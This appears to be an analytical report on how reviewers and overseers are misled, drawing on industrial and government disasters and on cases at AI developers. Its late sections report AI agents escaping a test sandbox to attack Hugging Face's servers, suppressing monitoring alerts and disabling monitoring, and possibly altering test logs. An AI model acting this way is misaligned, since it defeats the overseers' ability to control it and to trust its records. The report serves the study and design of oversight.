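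Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Lord Cullen, a judge who led several British safety inquiries, as saying that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". Haddon-Cave proposed calling them "risk cases" and making them much shorter. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objects more fundamentally that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She would have them look for ways in which it is unsafe. Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod team applied the method badly, and that no method works if the adviser doesn't read the reports. Both sides could be right, since a long document with a reassuring conclusion makes it easier not to read closely. AI developers' safety cases can have the same problem.

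The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases, according to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*. Acceptance is weak evidence of a recommendation's effect, and fatal military crashes are too rare and varied for a simple count to show whether the recommendations worked.

### The 737 MAX and the regulator's borrowed staff

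Boeing told airlines that pilots of the older 737 could fly its new 737 MAX without simulator training. It had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it. The MAX had new software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

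The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees work on the FAA's behalf but are paid by the company. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an unexpected MCAS activation within about four seconds. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. A US House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that several of the employees working for the FAA knew of this test and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents who did this work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

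Boeing also misled the FAA directly. Its engineers first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to low speeds, with about four times as much effect on the tail. Two of Boeing's technical pilots learned of the change in November 2016 and, according to facts Boeing accepted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, concealed it from the FAA group deciding how much training pilots needed. The group then left MCAS out of its report, and US airlines' manuals did not mention it. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

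In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After the first crash, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, although it estimated that there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. Regulators grounded the aircraft more than three years after the engineer raised the question.

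A 2020 law banned managers from interfering with employees who work on the FAA's behalf, gave the agency a say in choosing those employees, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems. It also set up an expert panel to examine the results. In 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. This evidence is among the most useful on any reform in the five cases because the panel examined whether the reviewers were actually independent.

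### The London Whale and the convenient risk model

In 2012 a London trading team at the American bank JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. Other traders called one member the London Whale because the team's positions were so large. The bank limited the team's *value at risk*, an estimate of the daily loss that the team should exceed on only one day in 20.

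The team's unit broke its risk limit in January 2012 and pushed the bank over the bank's limit as well. The chief executive approved a temporary increase, and the unit pressed for approval of a new risk model it had developed. When the bank adopted the model at the end of the month, the unit's measured risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The traders had not reduced their positions and went on to buy more.

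A separate group at JPMorgan was supposed to check new models, but the bank's own investigation found that the group had been under some pressure to work quickly and had done too little testing. The model ran on spreadsheets, and someone copied the data into them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices seem about half as volatile as they were. There is no sign that anyone planted the error. But if it had made risk look too high, somebody would probably have looked for it and soon found it, because the unit was over its limit.

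The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits in the first four months of the year. Limits that are breached so often without consequences soon stop working as warnings. The traders also began to value their positions more favourably, and the bank later had to correct its first-quarter results by $660 million before tax. The head of the unit stopped the trading in late March, and newspapers revealed the positions in April. In May the bank disclosed the losses and went back to the old model.

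American and British regulators fined JPMorgan about $1 billion over its 2012 trading losses. In 2014 the main regulator of American national banks set stricter standards for risk management and internal audit at large banks. Ten years later, it and the Federal Reserve fined JPMorgan about $350 million for failing to monitor trading on at least 30 markets for misconduct. This was a different control from those that failed in 2012, but the gap had lasted for years even though the earlier losses gave the bank good reason to check its controls.

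### Robodebt: getting past Cabinet

Of the five cases, Australia's Robodebt scheme comes closest to being an automated system with a misleading justification. From 2015 to 2019, the government used income averages to claim that people had been overpaid welfare benefits. It unlawfully recovered more than A$750 million from over 380,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt rushed, royal commission hears* (2023). Families and inquiries have linked the scheme to several suicides.

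Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office had only yearly figures, so the Robodebt system divided these by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The system would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year and treat that amount as unreported income in each fortnight without work. Unless the person could prove otherwise, they received a demand for repayment. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that this process was neither accurate nor lawful.

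Officials had evidence of both problems before the scheme began. In 2014 the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, found that just over 95% of debts calculated from averages differed from those calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the Royal Commission's findings. That same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that such debts might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 a senior official there strongly advised against the proposal.

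Human Services responded to the objection by changing the proposal's wording. Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for the proposal, removed references to "smoothing", "averaging" and the need for new legislation from a draft brief to the minister. Social Services got the need for legislation restored in softer language, and the minister, Scott Morrison, signed the brief in February. The version that reached a Cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

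Cabinet's procedure was supposed to catch such a problem. The proposal came with a checklist that included whether it required legislation, and the departments had to confirm the answer. Social Services could have insisted on a warning, but according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), Withnell had deliberately misled two Social Services officials by telling them the system would not use averaging, so the people with the legal expertise thought their objection no longer applied.

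Ministers had little chance of noticing because the proposal was one of 51 from a single portfolio, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks. Its members relied on summaries and seldom looked at the supporting documents. An AI developer's executives are in much the same position when they receive a two-page summary of several hundred safety tests.

Haste also contributed. Tenille Collins, an official who worked on the idea, testified that on 8 December 2014 colleagues were still changing the process they planned to test, and that two days later they had a draft policy proposal. Collins worried that they might be overlooking something important, though this was not a specific concern about the law. The government was pressing departments for savings and expected the scheme to save about A$1 billion.

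The department had another chance to stop after a pilot in 2015, in which about 60% of people did not respond when it tried to contact them, far more than officials had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, but according to a November email, it would not go to her. The Royal Commission could not tell whether she had been told the results in person or whether officials had been afraid to give her bad news.

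### Robodebt: defending the system

Once the scheme was running, its staff were among the first to object. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised the problem with supervisors in 2016. The Canberra Times reports that in January 2017 Campbell told staff the department had not changed how it calculated debts, and that Taylor wrote back to warn her that she was being misled. Taylor stressed that she had only raised concerns internally. The Royal Commission found that Campbell did not engage with what Taylor had said.

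By then the press was reporting many complaints, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government departments, had opened an inquiry. At a meeting that month, officials from Social Services did not mention the 2014 legal advice. Instead, the department asked one of the lawyers who had written it for new advice. The lawyer now defended averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission judged this new advice to be wrong and the result of pressure.

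The Ombudsman's office asked in February for any legal advice on averaging, and Social Services sent only the new advice. The office asked again because Human Services had already given it the minister's 2015 brief, which mentioned new legislation. Social Services then sent both pieces of advice and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the process after the first one. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that Serena Wilson, then a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or attempted to.

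The Ombudsman could compel documents and answers but did not use this power to resolve the contradiction, and did not seek independent legal advice. The final report in April 2017 relied on a letter from the head of Social Services, who said that the scheme complied with the law but had not seen the 2014 advice or asked whether any advice existed. Ministers and officials then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was sound. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the Royal Commission found that the report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". A weak outside check was probably worse than none here, because it gave the departments a better argument than they had before.

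Other warnings were not widely shared. In March 2017 a tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions ruled that averages could not prove a debt. An appeal would have risked a public ruling. Human Services did not appeal, and it went on averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind, so other people with debts could not learn of the ruling. The consultancy PwC had almost finished a critical report on the scheme when the work stopped, and Human Services paid for the report without receiving it. Social Services paid an outside law firm for advice in 2018 but left it as a draft, and the people who most needed to know about the advice did not hear of it.

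Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019, and the government could not easily ignore a court. It first tried to avoid a ruling by settling the individual claims. But preparing for the cases led it to consult the Solicitor-General, its second most senior lawyer, who advised in September that averaging did not comply with the law. Human Services took five weeks to tell its minister, and in November the government stopped relying on averages alone. The scheme was meant to save A$4.77 billion. By the Attorney-General's Department's figures, it saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

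### What the two Robodebt inquiries disagree about

The two inquiries agree that the proposal misled Cabinet, but they disagree about who was at fault. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell knew the proposal was misleading and kept quiet. It also concluded that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why his February brief had said that the plan needed new legislation and the March proposal did not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that neither had acted corruptly. It considered that Morrison, who had 51 proposals to get through, was entitled to rely on the department, and that if he had asked, he would probably have heard that Social Services now understood the scheme better.

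The two inquiries disagreed partly because they asked different questions. Corruption requires dishonesty or a breach of trust, which is harder to establish than carelessness. The second inquiry also agreed with many of the first one's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme. It quoted a judge's remark that, given a choice between "a stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece, complains that the inquiry accepted self-serving accounts and heard 39 witnesses in private. Hearings are private by default under the law, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge which inquiry weighed the testimony better.

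The dispute matters less to a company designing its checks than it did to the people accused. Executives, whether dishonest or merely overloaded, would be harder to mislead if the original advice came with the proposal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended including the original legal advice with proposals for new policies. It also recommended that departments and their staff have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with them. An AI developer could attach the full test log and any written objections to every deployment justification, since a summary can easily omit them.

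By February 2026, the government had reported carrying out the recommendations on Cabinet proposals and on the Ombudsman. It has been slower to act on automated systems. The Royal Commission had asked it to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report from November, says that public consultation on a framework ended in January 2025 and that the government had not given a date for a draft. A member of parliament introduced a separate bill in September 2026.

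In the same news report, the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, warns that the government could repeat Robodebt. Its example is a tool that decides how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates what they need, and the staff who assess them are not allowed to correct it. The Centre campaigns for stronger oversight and chose an example that supports its case, but a rule that stops staff from correcting known errors is hard to reconcile with the lessons of Robodebt.

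### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Form of deception | Failed check | Who raised the alarm | Time until it had effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Engineers' objection did not reach the top | Launch review, with no safety officer present | Thiokol engineers, in writing from July 1985 | None before the accident six months later |
| Nimrod | Unfinished hazard analysis presented as complete | Independent adviser | Nobody effectively, despite earlier incidents | None before the accident |
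| 737 MAX | Software change concealed from the regulator | Boeing staff working for the FAA | A Boeing engineer, in December 2015 | Over three years and two crashes |
| London Whale | Flawed model and favourable valuations | Model review and risk limits | Automatic limit alerts, then newspapers | About two months until trading stopped |
| Robodebt | Averaging left out of the Cabinet proposal, false account to the Ombudsman | Legal checklist and Ombudsman | Government lawyers in 2014, staff in 2016, a tribunal in 2017 | Five years |

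In four of the cases, someone inside the organisation noticed the problem early, so better detection alone would not have been enough. The warning had an effect soonest at JPMorgan, perhaps because losses appeared in the accounts every day. Robodebt lasted longest, and the people it harmed were poor, scattered and suspected of cheating. A misleading claim about an AI system's safety could also last for years if the harm is rare or falls on people the company doesn't hear from.

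Inquiries tend to conclude that reviewers need independence, access to the evidence and the power to stop a project, but the five cases support this only in part. Boeing's employees lacked independence, and the FAA group that set the training requirements lacked information. In three cases, however, reviewers had powers they did not use. QinetiQ had all it needed to refuse to approve the Nimrod safety case. Thiokol could have stopped the Challenger launch, because a senior NASA manager had said on the call that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. The Ombudsman could have demanded the missing documents.

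Reviewers therefore also need a reason to use their powers. Thiokol depended on NASA for business, and the Ombudsman's office preferred to cooperate with departments. The Federal Court, however, had to deal with any case that someone brought, and the government had to obey its ruling. A company could copy part of this by requiring its review body to answer every written objection before a release, with reasons the board can read. The company should also require the team to show that the system is safe, so that a reviewer who is unsure can say no.

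No court convicted anyone in any of the five cases. Prosecutors charged two JPMorgan traders but later dropped the charges. Australia's public service commission found that 12 officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times over Robodebt (Wong, 2024, *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music*), but it could impose penalties only on those still in the public service. Withnell and Wilson had retired, and their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial (Canberra Daily, *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*). In Becker's terms, the expected penalty for misleading a reviewer was close to zero for most individuals, although Boeing and JPMorgan paid large sums.

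### The checks that worked

Inquiries begin with a disaster, so they almost never examine a check that prevented one. Suppose that eight of ten disasters happened at organisations whose reviewers answered to the project's managers. If 80% of all organisations are set up this way, that figure is no evidence about whether independent review helps. Nobody has collected enough detail on the launches, safety cases and risk models that went well to compare them with the failures.

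Hindsight adds to the problem, because an investigator who knows that a seal failed will find the memos about seals and read them as warnings. In 1986, the shuttle's managers had a list of hundreds of other parts whose failure could destroy it, and memos about many of them. The engineer's question about the MAX's sensor was one of a vast number of emails. A reviewer who stopped every project after such a message would stop nearly all of them.

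Successful checks sometimes leave evidence. In August 2024 NASA decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its two astronauts, because some of its thrusters had failed and engineers could not agree on the risk. Boeing had argued that the capsule was safe. The empty capsule landed without trouble, so the decision may have saved the astronauts' lives or may only have kept them in space for several extra months. An AI developer will face the same uncertainty whenever its reviewers delay a release. It could still record each delay, the objection behind it and what further testing found. Over several years, these records would show how often the reviewers' doubts were justified.

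## Documented cases at AI companies

No public inquiry appears to have questioned an AI developer's executives about a release as thoroughly as the Robodebt commission questioned ministers and officials. Outsiders rely on lawsuits, regulators, journalists and the companies' own admissions, which vary greatly in strength as evidence. If a company admits to a false report in a signed agreement, that fact is settled. Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, but honest witnesses can misremember. The complaint that opens a lawsuit gives only one side's version.

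### OpenAI's deployment safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor at the time, had a joint deployment safety board (DSB) that was supposed to review new models before release. People who worked with the board have described several occasions in 2022 and 2023 when someone bypassed it or misreported its decisions.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board had completed a review. Microsoft denied this when The New York Times asked about it in 2024, but later confirmed it. It is less certain what OpenAI's directors heard about the test. According to a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Altman briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. One director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it only because an employee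 took her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the missing review had been more or less ignored.

The DSB could not prevent the India test because Microsoft already had the model. A review body that does not control access to a model depends on other people waiting for its approval.

At about the same time, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Hagey reports that Toner had asked for evidence of the approvals. This is a director's account, and no court has ruled on it. If it is accurate, Toner uncovered a false statement to the board just by asking for records.

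The directors also heard nothing in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner first said publicly in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of it on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*), and she repeated this under oath in 2026. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the whole board had been extremely concerned about the lack of communication. Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has children with him, so she had reason to help his case against OpenAI, but her testimony on this point agrees with Toner's.

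OpenAI's executives did not tell the board about the launch of ChatGPT, and nobody had to lie to keep it uninformed. The company regarded the product as a modest research preview of technology that was already largely public, and the executives may not have thought the launch important enough to mention. Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who reported from the courtroom, she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

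### A claim of legal clearance

In recorded testimony played in court on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, said that chief executive Sam Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

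Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that he and Altman were saying different things. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. That autumn Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote a memo to some of the directors with a section called "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". OpenAI's lawyer called it "the Turbo matter" when she questioned Sutskever about that section.

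Murati's sworn account is good evidence that Altman made the claim and that Kwon contradicted it, but weaker evidence of what Altman believed. He may have misunderstood something a lawyer said, or said he had clearance without knowing whether he did. Whatever he believed, the model would have gone without its review if Murati had taken his word for it.

This check took little effort, and it worked before the release. But it depended on Murati, who was senior enough to question the chief executive's word and knew whom to ask. An engineer three levels down might not have raised the question or known where to take it. If the DSB accepted exemptions only in writing and directly from the legal department, the check would not depend on someone being willing to question the chief executive.

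Going through the DSB also did not guarantee that a model was reviewed well. Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", that there was no clear-cut way to test their safety, and that the DSB's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

A similar dispute followed in early 2024 over Altman's plan to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture. According to Farrow and Marantz, he told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Jan Leike, who led one of those teams, sent him a message urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved the plan. Listeners can easily assume that a team told about a plan has approved it, and a speaker who wants the project to go ahead has little reason to correct them.

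### Altman's answer and the trial

Altman disputes that he is dishonest. On 12 May 2026 he testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Asked whether he always told the truth, he said there had surely been times in his life when he had not (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). He also said he had heard people call him deceptive (Bloomberg, 2026, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). None of these three articles includes a specific reply from him to Murati's story about legal clearance.

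OpenAI argued that Musk sued to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI. That is a good reason to be careful with the evidence his lawyers selected. It is less of a reason to dismiss Murati, although she now runs a rival company too. She said her criticism was entirely about management, and she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

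An outside law firm, WilmerHale, also investigated OpenAI after the board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023. It reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had found that a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, led to the dismissal. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

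Outsiders cannot check that conclusion because OpenAI never published a report. Farrow and Marantz say that the new directors received oral briefings and that people dispute who attended them. Mowshowitz considers the investigation "mostly fake" because, according to the magazine, it looked mainly for crimes. Zilis testified that her greatest concern was that the firm did not tell the public what had really happened. The finding about safety is also compatible with the directors' accounts. Toner attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. Misreporting a safety committee's decision would be part of such a pattern even if the product was safe.

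Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took about two hours to decide that he had sued too late, as Fortune (2026) reports. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, and Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS. No court has ruled on whether Altman lied about the DSB.

### How the directors handled their evidence

OpenAI's directors suspected their chief executive, Sam Altman, of misleading them, but they did much more to dismiss him than to investigate. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, describes how some of the directors asked Sutskever for screenshots and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

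Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever conceded that all the screenshots in the memo's section on the DSB had come from Murati. He had not asked Kwon about it, and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had opposed that. The memo suggested several people the directors might want to speak to, but as far as he knew, nobody had followed up. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had not learned any facts that changed his view.

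The memo and Murati's testimony therefore count as one source on the legal clearance, even though two senior executives made the accusation. The DSB's records and Kwon's account were available as a second source.

Sutskever's secrecy is understandable, since questions to Kwon might soon have reached Altman. But it also left the directors with little they could show when they dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. They said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Murati and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless they explained the decision or resigned within half an hour. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

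Murati supported Altman's return, although she had supplied most of the evidence against him. She testified that the board had not followed a process that people could trust. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Better evidence might not have kept the directors in their positions, because the staff owned valuable stakes in a company that seemed about to collapse. But if the DSB had regularly sent its decisions directly to the board, the board could have noticed a false report without a secret investigation.

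### Cruise: a video nobody explained

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Less than two months earlier, California had allowed Cruise to expand its paid driverless rides to the whole city at any hour, so the company's account of the crash was in effect an argument for keeping that permission.

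Cruise met city, state and federal officials the next day and planned to show them a video that included the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, concluded that in three of the meetings a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud because they meant to rely on the video to show it. More than 100 employees, including senior executives and lawyers, knew about the dragging before the meetings.

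California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and first saw the full footage on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the department the full video on 3 October. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive the regulators. It also found that executives had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that wrongly blamed the taxi for the first collision. This preoccupation could plausibly lead to self-deception, because people who are busy refuting a false accusation may not notice that they are leaving out facts that count against them. Cruise paid for the investigation, but the report was critical and the company published it.

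Cruise's written crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration left out the dragging. This omission is harder to excuse, because a bad connection cannot explain it. In November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. But the company's executives have never admitted intending to mislead officials in the meetings.

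Cruise paid $500,000 under that agreement, $1.5 million to the federal safety agency and $112,500 to a state regulator. These sums were small for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion, and the suspension of its permits did Cruise far more harm. The chief executive resigned, Cruise dismissed nine other senior managers, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. If other companies learned anything from the case, it was probably that regulators can stop a service they no longer trust.

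No internal check worked at Cruise, even though the truth was common knowledge within the company. Cruise needed one named person with the duty to compare what officials had been told with what the engineers knew and to correct any omission the same day, rather than a better way to detect omissions.

### Tesla: a rehearsed drive

In October 2016, Tesla published a video of a Model X driving through city streets and parking itself. The opening caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that "the car is driving itself".

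Ashok Elluswamy, who ran Tesla's Autopilot software, described how the company made the video in a 2022 deposition that Reuters reported in January 2023. The car followed a route that Tesla had mapped in three dimensions beforehand, a technique that customers' cars did not use. Drivers had taken control during practice runs, and a test car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while the team was trying to film it parking without a driver. The video did not mention the mapping, the drivers' interventions or the collision.

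Elluswamy defended the video by saying that it was meant to show what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could use in 2016. Musk had similarly told his staff, according to internal emails that Bloomberg obtained, that it was fine to "hardcode" part of the demonstration and that he would present it as something the car *would* be able to do. But the video's caption, which Bloomberg reports he dictated, was in the present tense.

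Sworn testimony from Elluswamy, a senior Tesla engineer, establishes how the company made the video, but whether Tesla meant to deceive buyers is still disputed. He testified in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in 2018 with Autopilot switched on. Tesla settled the case in 2024, so no jury decided whether the video had contributed to Huang's trust in the system.

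Journalists had reported parts of the story in 2021, but the full account took almost six years to come out, and only because a lawyer had the power to question an engineer. An internal reviewer could have learned it in an afternoon by asking for the log of the practice runs. When a company shows a demonstration to its decision-makers, it could include the number of attempts, the number of times a person intervened, and anything the team prepared specially.

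### Meta: a different model on the leaderboard

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The score placed Maverick second among all models.

That score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not to the version people could download. Meta disclosed the tuning in small print in its announcement. Users soon noticed that the leaderboard version gave longer answers with many more emojis. Within three days, LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests, changed its rules, and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. The downloadable version later entered the ranking in 32nd place.

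Meta replied that it routinely experiments with custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Meta itself disclosed the substitution in small print, and the main dispute is whether that disclosure was enough.

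*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the paper, but any developer could test models privately on request. If 27 variants are equally good and chance shifts each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer will look about 20 points better than it is, on average, and the developer can publish that score alone.

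This substitution was for marketing, and nobody's safety depended on it, but a developer could do the same in a safety test by testing a cautious version of the model and releasing a more obliging one. LMArena's users noticed the difference because they could download Maverick and compare the two versions. A review body can check that the tested and released models match if the test report and the release request both include a cryptographic hash of the model's files.

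### California's suit over OpenAI's testing

Most of these cases concern claims about a product. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite having evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

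The suit followed a breach in July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the company has since called it a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments.

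OpenAI acknowledges the breach and has published its own account of how the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Bonta also claims that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. He says the company has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations yet, and the state makes them "on information and belief", which means it believes they are true but has not yet proved them.

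OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Attorney General Bonta disputes that OpenAI engaged constructively, complaining that it answered his office's September subpoena mostly with public information and redacted messages.

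Other labs may have the same technical problem, as Pusateri says, but that does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its controls. The state may not need to show that anyone lied, because California's law on fraudulent business practices covers statements that are likely to deceive the public, whatever the speaker intended. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct.

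OpenAI's monitoring failed as a check in July. By its own account, the company learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Hugging Face, the victim, had a strong reason to investigate, and its servers kept records that OpenAI did not control.

Bonta also notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Models under test might also be able to change the automatic log of every test run, which weakens a remedy for selective reporting that otherwise looks strong.

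The complaint's opening pages do not allege that OpenAI's researchers deceived its executives. The executives may have believed their public assurances, or they may have known the controls were weak and accepted the risk. Internal reports from before July would help show which is true, and they are presumably among the documents the two sides are fighting over.

Farrow and Marantz describe an older gap between a safety promise and practice. In 2023 OpenAI announced that a new team working on how to control very advanced AI would receive 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the magazine that it received 1–2%. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept its better chips for commercial work. An auditor could have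 checked the promise against the company's records within a few months, although it concerned research spending and did not justify any particular release.

### The release OpenAI shelved

In the month that Bonta's office served its subpoena, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model follows the intentions of its developers and users. Of the cases here, only this one and Murati's involve a check that reportedly worked before a release.

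The review process was probably not the only reason OpenAI shelved the model. The company had just suffered an embarrassing breach, and an attorney general was investigating whether it took safety seriously. Releasing a model that had failed its own tests would have been unusually risky that September, even for executives who cared only about the company's legal position. OpenAI also lost fairly little by shelving it, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

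Almost everything outsiders know about the decision comes from the company or from people who spoke to journalists. Nobody has published the full test results, the pass marks or the reviewers' advice. So the review body may have the power to stop a release, or executives may have had their own reasons to stop this one. A better test would be a case where a model failed its tests and OpenAI delayed it despite losing a large contract or its lead over a competitor.

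The suit and the shelved release also concern different stages. OpenAI's main check, a review before release, could stop Astra from reaching customers but could not have prevented the July breach, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before there was a release to review.

### How each problem came to light

| Case | Strongest evidence | Reply | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
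| India test of GPT-4 | Microsoft's admission | Microsoft at first denied it | An employee told a director |
| Approval of GPT-4 features | A director's account | Altman denies being dishonest, in general terms | The director asked for evidence |
| Legal clearance to skip the DSB | Murati's sworn testimony | As above | Murati asked the lawyer |
| Cruise crash | Cruise's admission of a false report | Cruise said it had shown the full video | One agency spoke to another |
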